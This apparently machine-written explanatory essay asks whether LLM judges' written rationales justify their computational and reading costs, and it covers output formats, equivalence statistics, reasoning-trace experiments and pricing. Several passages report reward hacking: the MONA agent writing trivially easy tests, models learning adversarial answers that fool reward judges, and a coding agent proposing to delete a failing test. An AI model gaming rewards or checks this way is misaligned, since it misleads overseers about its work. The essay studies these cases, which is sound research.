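# Are written judge rationales worth their cost when they do not improve accuracy?

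## What a judge's rationale is, and what it means to add no accuracy

A judge is a language model that scores or compares the outputs or actions of another system. Developers use judges where human graders would be too slow or too expensive. A judge might rank chatbot answers, filter training data, or check an AI agent, which is a language model that acts in software by editing files or clicking through web pages. The judge's score, label or preference is its *verdict*. Many judges also write a *rationale*, which gives readers the reasons for the verdict in prose. Rationales take computation to generate and time to read. One common defence of them is that writing out reasons makes a judge more accurate. When it doesn't, rationales need another justification, chiefly that they give people a record to inspect.

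### Judges and step-value judges

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function, R = P(X, C), where P is the language model, X is the set of samples under evaluation, C is the context (instructions, criteria, worked examples), and R is the result. With one sample the judge gives an absolute score, with two it states a preference, and with more it can produce a ranking. R may include a rationale, but the definition does not require one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prints a typical prompt, which asks for a rating from 1 to 10, with a line for step-by-step analysis above the line for the score.

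A *step-value judge* scores a single action by how much it should help with the agent's long-run task. Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) point out in *AgentPRM* that an agent's actions, unlike the steps of a proof, are not clearly correct or incorrect. A wrong click on a website may do no harm, because the agent can press the back button, while a detour to the login page looks like a step backward but is necessary before the agent can post a comment. They therefore define the value of an action *a* in a situation *s*, written Q(s, a), as the expected success of the whole task if the agent takes *a* and then carries on as it usually does. Subtracting the value of the situation itself gives the progress the action made.

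A coding agent might be told to make a project's test suite pass. One test fails, and the agent proposes to delete it. The suite would then pass, but whether the deletion helps the long-run task of producing working software depends on what the test was for.

Final outcomes are a poor guide to single actions of this kind, because a reward for the outcome gives every action in an episode the same credit (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?*, 2026). *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) therefore has a judge rate each action of a phone-operating agent +1 (necessary), 0 (harmless but useless) or −1 (off course). *Just-In-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a scale from −3 to +3 that combines the action's usefulness with the judge's certainty.

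Liu and colleagues tested whether such scores help train an agent in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Their judge was Jev, a commercial model that returns a choice or a probability but no text. A small agent trained on outcomes alone completed 72.8% of the tasks. When Jev also scored each action after the episode for whether it had helped, the agent completed 82.9%. When Jev instead scored whether the task would succeed, the agent completed only 69.3%, because a judge given the whole episode has the same answer to that question at every step. Across their experiments, the queries cost 22 to 30 dollars per training run. A step-value judge can therefore be useful without writing reasons.

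There is also a safety argument for training an agent on an overseer's approval of single steps, which is that it can reduce reward hacking, or behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would not want. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) had an agent write test cases for a programming problem and then write code, which they graded by the agent's own tests. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits early actions with later rewards, and here the agent learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy. Its code passed them but did badly on held-out tests. In their alternative, the agent learns to choose the action that maximises r<sub>I</sub> + r<sub>A</sub>, where r<sub>I</sub> is the immediate reward and r<sub>A</sub> is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. This training does not credit an action with later rewards, so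 the agent gains nothing by writing an easy test to pass later. With the same supervision, this agent's code did better on the held-out tests.

The approval must be based on foresight. When Farquhar and colleagues instead computed it by letting a frozen model finish the episode and grading the result, reward hacking returned. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) raises the same worry about an overseer that rewards scientific experiments for statistical significance. The hindsight judge of Liu and colleagues looks at consequences, and its scores supplement an outcome reward, so it addresses the problem of credit but not reward hacking. With approval training, the agent will not learn good strategies that its overseer fails to understand, and hacks that need only one step remain possible. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. Still, the more an agent's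 foresight comes from a judge's approvals, the more reason its supervisors have to ask what those approvals are based on.

### Four forms of output

A judge can deliver its verdict in four ways, which differ in whether any text can influence it.

- **Score-only.** The judge outputs a verdict and no text, so there is nothing to influence it.
- **Rationale-first.** The judge writes its reasons and then the verdict. The reasons can influence the verdict.
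- **Score-first.** The judge writes the verdict and then the reasons. The reasons cannot influence it.
- **Reasoning trace.** A reasoning model produces a longer working text before its answer, which the developer may show or hide. The trace can influence the verdict. If the answer also contains a displayed rationale, that rationale can influence the verdict only where it comes first.

The order matters because a language model generates text from left to right and conditions each new word on the earlier ones. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) expresses the difference in formulas. For a task *x* and the steps *s* so far, a score-only judge computes r = σ(f(x, s)), where σ maps the result to between 0 and 1. A judge that thinks first generates a critique *z* from *x* and *s*, then computes r = h(x, s, z). The text can change the score only because *z* is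 an input to h.

Chen, Chu and Nakayama (2024), in *LLM as a Scorer*, tested how asking for reasons before or after a score affected the scores given to 25 sets of flawed dialogues, on a scale where 10 meant severe problems. One version of GPT-4 gave a mean of 3.13 with a score alone, 3.26 with the score before the reasons, and 5.34 with the reasons before the score. For a later version, the order made little difference. They did not compare the scores with human ratings, so the experiment shows that written reasons can change a score, but not whether they make it more accurate. The mean for a version of GPT-3.5 rose from 4.51 to 5.49 when the prompt asked for reasons *after* the score. Reasons written after a score cannot influence it, but the request for them is part of the prompt and may still have an effect.

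In *AutoSec-RAN* (2026), a system for security analysis of mobile networks, the judge gives four sub-scores before writing a short rationale, to keep the rationale from influencing the scores. However, *Leveraging LLMs for Dialogue Quality Measurement* (2024) found that scores written first did not always match the reasons that followed. Score-only judges are now sold commercially. OpenAI's Decisions API, generally available since October 2026, returns a probability, a choice or a score, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、判断処理に特化した「Decisions API」を一般提供 GPT-6 Lunaを基盤に高速化* (2026).

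Developers can also turn an ordinary judge into a score-only one by reading the verdict from the probabilities of its first word, but this is risky. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports that three of its judges did not begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of the pairs, and that reading one from the first word anyway mostly picked whichever answer was listed first. On up to 5.5% of pairs, a judge began with one verdict and reached the other after its reasoning. Anyone running a score-first judge therefore has to decide in advance which verdict counts.

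In *SLMJury* (2026), reasoning models that always think before answering used up a budget of ten tokens (word fragments) before they gave any verdict. Even if such a model prints its score before its rationale, it has already written a reasoning trace before both. The rationale then has no influence on the verdict, and the reader may not see the trace that influenced it.

### When a rationale adds no accuracy

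*Accuracy* is the share of verdicts that agree with a trusted reference label, usually from human experts. If the judge gives a score from 0 to 10, the evaluators must first define agreement, for example by counting any score below 5 as a vote to reject. Let Δ be a judge's accuracy with a rationale minus its accuracy without one, on the same items. The rationale *adds no accuracy* when |Δ| is less than a margin ε that the evaluators fixed before they saw the data.

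The margin is needed because no test on a finite sample can show that Δ is exactly zero, and because failing to find a difference proves little. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, note that a non-significant result can mean that there is no difference worth caring about, or that the data are too few or too noisy to reveal one. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes a remedy that uses two one-sided tests, one against the hypothesis that Δ is at least ε and the other against the hypothesis that Δ is at most −ε. At the usual 5% level, both tests reject exactly when the 90% confidence interval for Δ lies inside the margin. Brom (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, reports "no difference detected", never equivalence, when an interval contains zero but meets none of his criteria.

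Whether a study can show that two versions of a judge are equally accurate depends heavily on the number of items. Suppose that the two versions differ in correctness on 10% of the items and that these differences cancel out, so the observed Δ is zero. With 500 items, the 90% interval extends about 2.3 points either way, which is too wide to show equivalence within 2 points. With 2,000 items, it extends about 1.2 points, which is narrow enough. This problem arose in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification* (2026), where the margin was 2 points but even an observed difference of zero could have shown equivalence only at margins of 2.3 to 2.9. Although the rationale in the example above adds no net accuracy, it corrects 5% of the verdicts and spoils another 5%. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which compares models before and after compression, reports harmful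 and beneficial flips separately, partly because they offset each other in the net figure.

A margin of 2 points is common, but no general rule requires it. Brom chose it because it was the smallest difference his sample could detect, and he advises a smaller margin where wrong actions have serious consequences. For a judge that scores 100,000 actions, a 2-point drop in accuracy means 2,000 more wrong verdicts. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends basing the margin on something concrete, such as a service agreement or a known noise level.

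Brom also says that one method has an efficiency gain over another when it uses less of some resource and its results are no worse, or worse by less than the margin. A score-only judge that matches an explaining judge's accuracy with fewer generated tokens meets this definition. That would settle the question if only accuracy and tokens mattered.

### The same score, with and without reasons

In the earlier example, a coding agent proposes to delete a failing test. One judge returns only a score, 3 out of 10. A second judge returns the same score and adds that the test covers refunds to expired cards and that the project's specification requires these refunds. An engineer can check both claims by opening the test and reading the specification. The two judges are equally accurate because their scores match. Both are right if the reference label is "reject", and both are wrong if the requirement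 lapsed last year and the deletion was harmless. But if they are wrong, an engineer who reads the rationale has a specific claim to look up and may find the mistake.

Three properties of a rationale are easy to run together here.

A rationale is *legible* when a competent reader can follow and check it. "The test covers refunds to expired cards" is legible, but "This action is less appropriate" is not, because it is easy to read but gives an engineer nothing to check. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) uses a similar standard for comparisons of two answers. A rationale counts as good if it identifies a specific, substantive fault or strength, and fails if it offers only generic praise or remarks on formatting.

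A rationale is *faithful* when it names the factors that actually produced the verdict. Suppose the judge gave a score of 3 because a label showed that the proposal came from a cheap model. That label is a *cue*, a feature that should not affect the verdict. The rationale's remarks about refunds would then be legible, and even true, but not faithful.

A rationale is *auditable* when a third party can later check the verdict against recorded reasons and evidence. An auditor can repeat the engineer's check a year later if the log keeps the rationale together with the version of the code and the specification that the judge saw, but not if the log keeps only the sentence about refunds and the test itself is gone. In one procedure in *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), the judge builds such a record before scoring. It collects notes with cited passages, the notes are locked, and it may base its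 scores only on them.

### The case for rationales and the case against

The case for rationales is that they help with oversight, debugging and accountability even when they don't improve accuracy. A supervisor who must allow or block the deletion can check the judge's reasons for giving a 3. With only the score, the supervisor has to trust it or redo the work. A developer who sees the judge repeatedly cite lapsed requirements knows to look for the fault in the documents it reads. And if someone later asks why the agent could not delete the test, the reasons recorded at the time of the decision are on file. *RM-R1* (2025) says that models that output only a number often score well on benchmarks but generally lack interpretability.

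Rationales also use tokens and time, can encourage misplaced trust, and may be unfaithful. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), keeping only the score cut each judgement from about 150 tokens to 10, and people also need time to read rationales. Readers may also become less careful. *Over-reliance* means accepting a wrong verdict that the reader would have rejected without the assistance, and a fluent paragraph about refunds could well encourage it. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that models are susceptible too, with ordinary plausible explanations shifting judges' verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion. If the stated reasons did not produce the verdict, a developer who corrects the specification will leave the real cause, such as the label on the proposal, unchanged.

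## When written reasoning leaves a judge no more accurate

Judges are often more accurate when they write before they decide, especially when they have to check a calculation or code. On other tasks the gain is small or absent, and a written explanation sometimes makes the scores worse. Most of the evidence concerns reasoning traces, because experimenters usually switch a model's reasoning mode on and off rather than vary the rationale it displays. A trace might add ten points of accuracy while the paragraph the reader sees adds nothing, so these results are only indirect evidence about rationales.

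### Reasoning traces help most when there is something to check

In *Reasoning Is Not Free*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared judges with reasoning on and off. The judges were open Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, tested on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. For each prompt, the judge picks the better of two responses, and a label gives the correct choice. Because each model ran in both modes, any difference in accuracy comes mainly from the written reasoning.

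Written reasoning improved accuracy most clearly in mathematics and coding. It helped little in safety and knowledge, and in some cases accuracy fell. Overall, it raised the largest judge's accuracy from 82.2% to 87.9% but used about six times as many tokens. Larger judges more often gave the same verdict with and without written reasoning, because they were already fairly accurate without it.

Three of their cases suggest why the effect of written reasoning depends so much on the subject. One mathematics problem required counting factors of 7. Without written reasoning, the judge preferred the more detailed solution, which had miscounted the contribution of 49. With it, the judge redid the count and picked the correct solution. In another case, one response attributed the red colour of Mars to copper oxide, and the judge caught the mistake both with and without written reasoning. On a medical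 question, written reasoning led the judge to the wrong verdict. It fixated on an option about a tuning fork and marked down the better response for not choosing it, though it had judged the question correctly without reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues told the judge to write an explanation before its verdict in both modes, and asked for only a short explanation when reasoning was off. Their experiment therefore measures what a long reasoning trace adds to a written rationale, but not what the rationale itself adds.

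They also trained a router, a small network that turns reasoning on only where it predicts the most benefit within a fixed token budget. In training, they gave extra weight to the examples that would hurt its performance most if the mix of questions changed. On items like those in its training data, the router matched and often beat the always-reasoning judge at about half the cost.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, reach a more favourable conclusion about reasoning traces. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on RewardBench, and showed the models each pair of responses in both orders so that a preference for the first position could not distort the result. They report that reasoning raised accuracy by about 10 points. The table gives accuracy in percent, first without a trace and then with one.

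| RewardBench category | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 64.0 → 83.0 | 86.5 → 93.0 | 95.1 → 96.1 |
| Chat Hard | 44.5 → 46.6 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 |
| Safety | 47.8 → 48.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 84.2 → 87.7 |
| Reasoning | 51.5 → 70.3 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 77.1 → 96.1 |

Every model gained about 19 points or more in the Reasoning category, which consists of mathematics and code. The largest model also improved a lot on Chat Hard, which contains subtle comparisons. It was already right 95% of the time on ordinary chat, so it had little room to improve there.

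Safety is the exception. The two smaller judges gained less than half a point there from reasoning, and the smallest stayed below the 50% expected from guessing. A written rubric helped the 4B model much more than a trace did, bringing it to 95.3% on Safety without reasoning. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, which requires the judge to apply a policy. A judge that lacks the policy's definition of a good refusal can't work it out by thinking longer. Similarly, a longer trace probably won't help a judge assess the coding agent's plan to delete a failing test if nothing in the judge's context states what the test is for.

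Work on verifying mathematical solutions step by step also favours written reasoning. *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025) introduces ThinkPRM, a verifier that writes out a check of each step before marking it correct or incorrect. ThinkPRM was trained on about 1% of the step labels in a standard data set, yet it outperformed score-only verifiers trained on all of them. *GenPRM* (2025) describes a verifier that also writes and runs code to check a step before judging it. Both verifiers check steps through the text they write, so removing that text would probably make them less accurate. But they differ from the score-only verifiers in training as well as in output. The results also may not carry over to step-value judges, because a step in a proof can be plainly right or wrong, while most actions of an agent can't, as Xi and colleagues pointed out.

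### An explanation before the score can discard information

Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested a format closer to a displayed rationale. They asked four models from 2024 for either a judgement alone or a brief explanation followed by a judgement. They also varied how they read the score.

Before a judge model prints a score from 1 to 9, it assigns a probability to each possible score. Developers normally use the most likely score, but they can instead use the probability-weighted mean, which also reflects the less likely scores. Suppose the judge gives answer A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6, and gives answer B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8. The most likely score is 7 for both, but the means are 6.6 and 7.4, which shows that the judge prefers B. If the judge first writes that each answer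 is clear and complete apart from a small omission, that sentence may push nearly all the probability onto 7 for both answers, making their means almost equal.

Wang and colleagues found that explanations narrowed the spread of the judge's scores in every comparison of spread they report. When GPT-4o scored single responses on RewardBench, the standard deviation of its scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.103 without an explanation and 0.039 with one. Accuracy often fell too. When the researchers took the mean of Llama-3.1-8B's scores, its accuracy was 79.3% without an explanation and 72.7% with one. Across the models and data sets, leaving out the explanation gave the better result in 30 of 40 comparisons that used mean scores.

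An explanation can appear to help or hurt depending on how the developer reads the score. When GPT-4o explained itself before scoring single responses, its accuracy rose from 84.0% to 85.1% using the most likely score, but fell from 88.0% to 87.4% using the mean. A developer who looked only at the printed, most likely scores would conclude that the explanation added about a point of accuracy, although using the mean without an explanation would have been more accurate than either.

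Explanations usually improved accuracy, however, when the judge had to name the better of two responses without scoring them. Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for judging, reached 75.4% on the MT-Bench data with an explanation and 33.4% without one, again using the probabilities. A small model seems to need some intermediate writing to compare two long texts. Yet the same model reached 81.6% when it scored each response separately without explanation, so changing the difficult format helped more than adding an explanation to make up for it.

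These judges are old, and none of them produced a long reasoning trace by default. A current reasoning model may already have settled on a score in its trace. If so, a short explanation afterwards would have little spread left to remove, so it would do less harm but also contribute less.

### Less reasoning, same accuracy

In the most recent comparison, *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten current reasoning models mark Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to 600 very difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam as correct or incorrect. They tested each model with every combination of three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. This made 60 versions of the judge.

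Average accuracy was 96.5% at the default effort and 96.4% at low effort. When only the effort changed, 2.0% of the verdicts switched. The extra reasoning seems to have improved accuracy very little for this task.

The task was easy for judges, however, because they saw the verified answer to each question and mostly had to decide whether two answers matched. Judges at low effort could also still do some reasoning. The reference labels are another weakness. Where at least 90% of the 60 versions agreed, which happened on 553 of the 600 items, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took the majority's verdict as the correct label. All 60 versions agreed on 429 of those items, so none could be counted as wrong there, even if they all made the same mistake.

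As in the Qwen3 experiments, the finding concerns reasoning traces. The judges returned only a verdict, without a rationale for a reader. A supervisor can take the finding as a reason to try a lower effort setting on simple checks, but it doesn't show that the same judges would have been just as accurate if they had also written a rationale.

### Why "no difference found" is weaker than "no difference"

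Suppose that a developer runs a judge on 1,000 items, once with written reasoning and once without. Let *b* be the number of items that only the reasoning version gets right, and *c* the number that only the other version gets right. Items on which both are right, or both wrong, don't affect the difference in accuracy, which is

Δ = (b − c) / n,

where n is the number of items. Its standard error, which measures how much Δ would vary from one sample of items to another, is approximately

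√(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

If the versions disagree in correctness on 10% of the 1,000 items, and the disagreements split evenly, then b = c = 50. The observed difference is zero, and the standard error is √100 / 1,000, or 1 percentage point. The 95% confidence interval extends about 2 points on either side of zero, so this null result excludes only differences above about 2 points. The 90% interval used in the equivalence test extends about 1.6 points on either side, so the result meets a 2-point margin.

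If the split is slightly uneven, with b = 59 and c = 41, the reasoning version is 1.8 points better, with a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 3.8. A paper would probably report no significant difference because the interval contains zero, but the data are quite compatible with a gain of 3 points. To show equivalence within 1 point at this rate of disagreement, the developer would need about 2,700 items even if the observed difference were zero.

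Using the same items for both versions already makes the comparison considerably more precise. If the developer gave each version its own 1,000 items, and both were right about 85% of the time, the standard error of the difference would be 1.6 points instead of 1.

The October 2026 comparison of effort levels does well on this test. For a typical judge, whose verdict switches on 2% of the 600 items, the standard error is about 0.6 points. An observed difference of 0.1 points rules out a true difference of much more than 1 point, at least for this task and these labels. Results for single categories are much less certain. If the two modes disagreed on 10% of JudgeBench's 308 knowledge items, for example, a 95% interval would extend about 3.5 points either way, so "little improvement" in that category could hide an effect that matters to a developer.

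Mistakes in the reference labels also make differences look smaller. If each item has two possible verdicts and the labels are wrong with probability *q*, independently of the judge's mistakes, a true difference of Δ is measured as (1 − 2*q*)Δ. With 15% of the labels wrong, a true gain of 2.5 points would be measured as 1.75 points, which is within a 2-point margin.

Human labels are unreliable enough for this to matter. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that on complex tasks, people's preferences between two answers changed for about a third of the pairs when the answers swapped places. This figure measures inconsistency, not wrong labels, so it can't be used directly as *q*, but it gives little reason to assume that *q* is close to zero.

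### What an unchanged average can hide

Even a well-established null result concerns only average accuracy, where corrected and spoiled verdicts can cancel out. In the comparison of effort levels, the judges gave 18,000 verdicts at each setting, and about 360 verdicts differed between the two. The judges made 623 errors at the default setting and 644 at the low setting, so the additional reasoning must have corrected roughly 190 verdicts and spoiled about 170. On the 47 items where the judges disagreed most, 13.5% of verdicts switched, while accuracy stayed at about 64%.

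The average over ten models also hides differences between them. Lower effort reduced the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Terra from 96.1% to 95.1% but raised that of DeepSeek V4 Pro from 96.1% to 96.7%. With 600 items, these changes may be due to chance, but the average may not describe the particular judge a developer uses. The developer can run each version several times on the same items to see whether the changes in verdict are consistent or random. If the same kinds of item benefit from reasoning each time, it would be worth reasoning only on those, and a router could identify them. If the changes are random, a router would have no pattern to use.

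Two judges with the same accuracy can also make different kinds of mistake. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Changing from the shortest prompt to the longest lowered average accuracy only from 96.6% to 96.0%, but it lowered leniency from 81.3% to 52.4%. Out of 12,000 verdicts with each prompt, wrong acceptances fell from about 330 to 250, and wrong rejections rose from about 76 to 226. A supervisor would be unlikely to treat these errors as equal, because a wrong acceptance could let the coding agent delete a test that customers depend on, while a wrong rejection leaves an obsolete test in place for another day. This shift came from the prompt. When only the reasoning effort changed, leniency moved by about two points, so the extra reasoning in this experiment had little effect on the number or kind of errors.

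Accuracy on an ordinary test set may not show how well a judge resists bias, because the set may not contain the cue that misleads the judge in use. If no test item carries a label naming a cheap model, for example, two judges can have identical accuracy even though one of them would follow such a label. Jayarao and colleagues therefore added cues to 1,000 items and recorded how often the 4B judge kept its original choice. When they inserted a claim that 90% of people preferred one response, the judge kept its choice in 91.8% of cases with a reasoning trace and 86.6% without one. When they lengthened the worse response, it kept its choice in 83.5% of cases with a trace and 73.9% without. Averaged over all the cues, consistency was about 91% with a trace and about 85% without.

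In the two chat categories, however, the judge with a trace was slightly more likely to change its verdict when told that a response came from a particular system or from a human expert.

Feng and colleagues found a smaller benefit from deeper reasoning, which made judges only slightly more consistent. Their test suite, SAGE, needs no reference labels. It has 650 questions with six answers each, and the judge compares every pair of answers in both orders. The first measure is the share of pairs on which the judge's preference between the answers changes when their order is swapped. The second is the smallest number of preferences that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking of the six. Even the best models tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, failed to keep a consistent preference in nearly a quarter of the difficult cases. Having the judge write its own criteria for each question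 and then apply them to all the pairs helped more than deeper reasoning, reducing the first measure by 16.1% and the second by 11.0%.

This suggests that what a judge writes may matter more than how much it writes. Using the same criteria for every comparison constrains the judge in a way that writing a new argument for each pair does not. However, a judge can be consistent without being accurate. One that always preferred the longer answer would score perfectly on both of SAGE's measures. In the experiments with added cues, accuracy generally rose along with consistency, so neither study shows reasoning improving resistance to bias without changing accuracy. The studies do show that a developer has to measure consistency and accuracy separately.

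A judge's average accuracy on a benchmark can mislead most seriously when a developer uses the judge to train another model. The benchmark contains only answers collected beforehand, but training pushes the model toward whatever answers the judge scores highly, including strange ones that no benchmark contains. Two judges that agree on ordinary answers may score those strange answers very differently.

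*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes an experiment that used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard. The large model labeled preferences between answers, and smaller judges, some with reasoning traces and some without, learned from these labels. The smaller judges then supplied the reward for training further models, which the large model graded. Models trained against judges without reasoning readily learned to hack the reward, scoring well with their own judge but not with the gold standard. Models trained against reasoning judges earned high grades from the gold standard.

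Some of that success was deceptive, because the models had learned to write adversarial answers. These answers also won high scores from other judges on Arena-Hard, a popular benchmark that uses a language model as its judge. Reasoning protected the small judges against simpler hacks, but the models trained against them learned other hacks that also worked on the gold standard. Since reasoning judges also tend to do better on fixed benchmarks, the experiment doesn't show what written reasoning adds when accuracy is equal. It does show that developers shouldn't rely on a fixed benchmark to decide whether two judges are interchangeable as sources of reward. Before dropping the reasoning from such a judge, a developer should train a small model against each version and have people read the outputs.

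## What rationales cost in computation and in readers' time

At current prices, a short rationale costs about an eighth of a cent to generate, but reading it can take 65 cents' worth of a person's time. Generating millions of rationales therefore costs relatively little, but paying people to read them all would be impractical. The money spent on rationales could also buy a more accurate judge, which matters most when the rationales don't improve accuracy.

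### Why output costs more than input

A language model first reads the whole prompt in one parallel pass (*prefill*), then writes its answer one token at a time, with one full pass per token (*decode*). A judge can therefore read a 3,000-token prompt in a single pass, but it needs another 250 passes to write a 250-token rationale.

Prefill and decode need roughly the same arithmetic per token, but prefill uses the hardware much more efficiently. According to *The Cost of Context* (2026), prefill keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy, while in decode the chip spends most of its time loading data from memory. Servers reduce this waste by decoding many requests together, so that each load of the model's weights serves all of them. However, each request has its own key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every earlier token. The model rereads the whole cache for each new token,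 and requests can't share that work, according to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026). *SweetSpot* (2026) notes that decode often takes most of the total time for long outputs.

The key-value cache also reduces the computation needed for repeated input. If two prompts begin with the same text, the provider can keep the stored results from the first and skip that part of the prefill for the second. This suits a step-value judge, which might compare four possible actions at the same point in a task. If the developer puts the proposed action last, the four prompts share the instructions and history and differ only at the end. A rationale is new text each time, so caching can't reduce the computation needed to write it.

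### The bill for one training run

The cost of one judgement is

C = n<sub>in</sub> p<sub>in</sub> + n<sub>out</sub> p<sub>out</sub>,

where n<sub>in</sub> and n<sub>out</sub> are the numbers of input and output tokens, and p<sub>in</sub> and p<sub>out</sub> are their prices.

Suppose a developer trains an agent on 20,000 episodes of 40 steps, and a judge scores four candidate actions at each step. That makes 3.2 million judgements. If each has 3,000 input tokens, at $1 per million, the input costs $9,600. A bare score of about five tokens, at $5 per million, adds $80. Including a 250-token rationale with every score adds another $4,000, which brings the total to about 1.4 times the score-only cost.

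The table gives the cost of the run with and without a 90% discount on cached input. It leaves out the $80 for the scores.

| Output | Input at full price | All input cached |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | $9,600 | $960 |
| 250-token rationale | $13,600 (1.4×) | $4,960 (5.2×) |
| 2,000-token reasoning trace | $41,600 (4.3×) | $32,960 (34×) |
| Trace and rationale | $45,600 (4.8×) | $36,960 (39×) |

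The rationale costs $4,000 in either column, but it makes up most of the bill when the input is cached. In practice the ratio will usually fall between 1.4 and 5, because a provider has to process a text once before reusing it and may charge extra for storing it. If input for the first of the four judgements at each step is billed at 1.25 times the normal price and input for the other three at a tenth, the input costs $3,720 and rationales roughly double the bill. If the history also stays in the cache from one step to the next, the ratio moves closer to 5.

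Reasoning traces cost much more than displayed rationales. Providers generally charge for traces at the output price, even when they hide the traces from the user. A judge that reasons for 2,000 tokens before each verdict costs more than four times as much as a score-only judge, which is why a router that reasons only on selected items can save so much. If a developer is already paying for the trace, a displayed rationale adds only about 10% to the bill.

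The illustrative prices are close to real ones. Anthropic's *Pricing*, as of late November 2026, lists Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, and half as much for batches of requests that can wait. OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists the same standard prices for GPT-6.2 Sol, which also has a half-price tier. Claude Haiku 5.5, which Anthropic recommends for high-volume tasks such as classification, costs $0.10 and $0.50, so the run would cost $960 with scores alone, and rationales would add $400. Output costs five times as much as input for all these models, so the ratios in the first column hold whichever model the developer picks.

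The ratios in the second column may be too low because they are based on cached input costing a tenth of the normal input price. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Sol, it costs a twentieth. At that price, a score-only run with fully cached input would cost $480, and adding rationales would make it more than nine times as expensive.

### Waiting and storage

The formula leaves out the time an agent spends waiting. At an illustrative speed of 100 tokens per second, a 250-token rationale takes 2.5 seconds to write and a 2,000-token trace takes 20 seconds. If the agent waits for a verdict at each of its 40 steps and the judge scores the four candidates in parallel, rationales add 100 seconds to an episode and traces add more than 13 minutes.

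This delay matters only when something has to wait for the verdict. A judge that scores episodes after they end can run slowly and use the half-price batch service. A judge that must allow or block an action before it happens can't use the batch service, so all the dollar figures above double at the standard price of Claude Sonnet 5.5. For some of its larger models, Anthropic also offers a mode that produces output up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price.

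With a score-first judge, the agent can continue as soon as it receives the score, while the judge finishes its rationale in the background. The tokens cost the same in either order, but a rationale-first judge makes the agent wait for the whole text, which is hard to justify if the rationale doesn't improve accuracy.

Storing the rationales is cheap by comparison. A token of English text takes up about four bytes, so 3.2 million rationales of 250 tokens each take up about 3.2 gigabytes. Keeping them would cost about $110 a year at OpenAI's price for searchable file storage, $0.10 per gigabyte per day, and less in ordinary storage. An auditor would also need the inputs that the judge saw. Storing a separate copy of the inputs for every judgement would take twelve times the space and cost about $1,300 a year, though most of those copies would repeat the same histories.

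### Readers' time

A 250-token rationale is about 190 words long and takes about 47 seconds to read at 240 words per minute, a plausible speed for silent reading. Reading all 3.2 million rationales would take one person about 42,000 hours, or roughly 21 years of full-time work.

If the reviewer's time costs $50 an hour, reading one rationale costs about 65 cents, more than 500 times what it cost to generate. Reading them all would cost about $2.1 million. The $4,000 the developer spent generating the rationales would pay for 80 hours of reading, enough for about 6,000 of them, or one in every 500.

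Even these figures are too low for a reader who also checks the rationale's claims. An engineer could easily spend five minutes checking one rationale's claims about the refund test against the code and the specification.

RAND, a research organisation, compared language models with non-experts as graders. In several cases, a model with a single rubric was at least as accurate as the non-experts and took less than a thousandth of the time and money. If a person had to read a paragraph explaining every grade, most of that saving would disappear.

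So people will never read most of the rationales in a run of this size. Keeping the unread ones can still be useful, because an engineer can search them after something goes wrong, and nobody knows beforehand which will be needed. But the benefit has to come from the small share that somebody opens, so developers have reason to consider sampling and to keep rationales short. Cutting them from 250 tokens to 50 would save $3,200 on generation and reduce the reading time for each from 47 seconds to about 9. For the coding agent, 50 tokens is enough to name the test, what it covers and the specification that requires it.

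### What else the money could buy

If rationales don't improve accuracy, the developer should compare them with other uses of the same money that do. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, measured the cost and benefit of several alternatives on 1,753 examples from RewardBench 2. Each example contains a question and four responses, one of them correct. The judge scores each response from 1 to 10, and its verdict counts as right only if the correct response scores higher than each of the other three.

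The improvement that needed the least computation was adding one sentence to the prompt about what matters for the type of question. For mathematics, Lail and Markham told the judge to focus on whether the reasoning was valid, the steps correct and the final answer accurate. They finalized these sentences before collecting any data, so they couldn't choose the ones that happened to work. The other main improvement was an ensemble, in which the same model scores each response eight times and the developer takes the mean.

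| Judge | Accuracy | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one score | 71.7% | 1.0× |
| GPT-5.4, one score, with criterion | 74.7% | 1.1× |
| GPT-5.4, eight scores | 81.5% | 5.0× |
| GPT-5.4, eight scores, with criterion | 83.6% | 5.3× |
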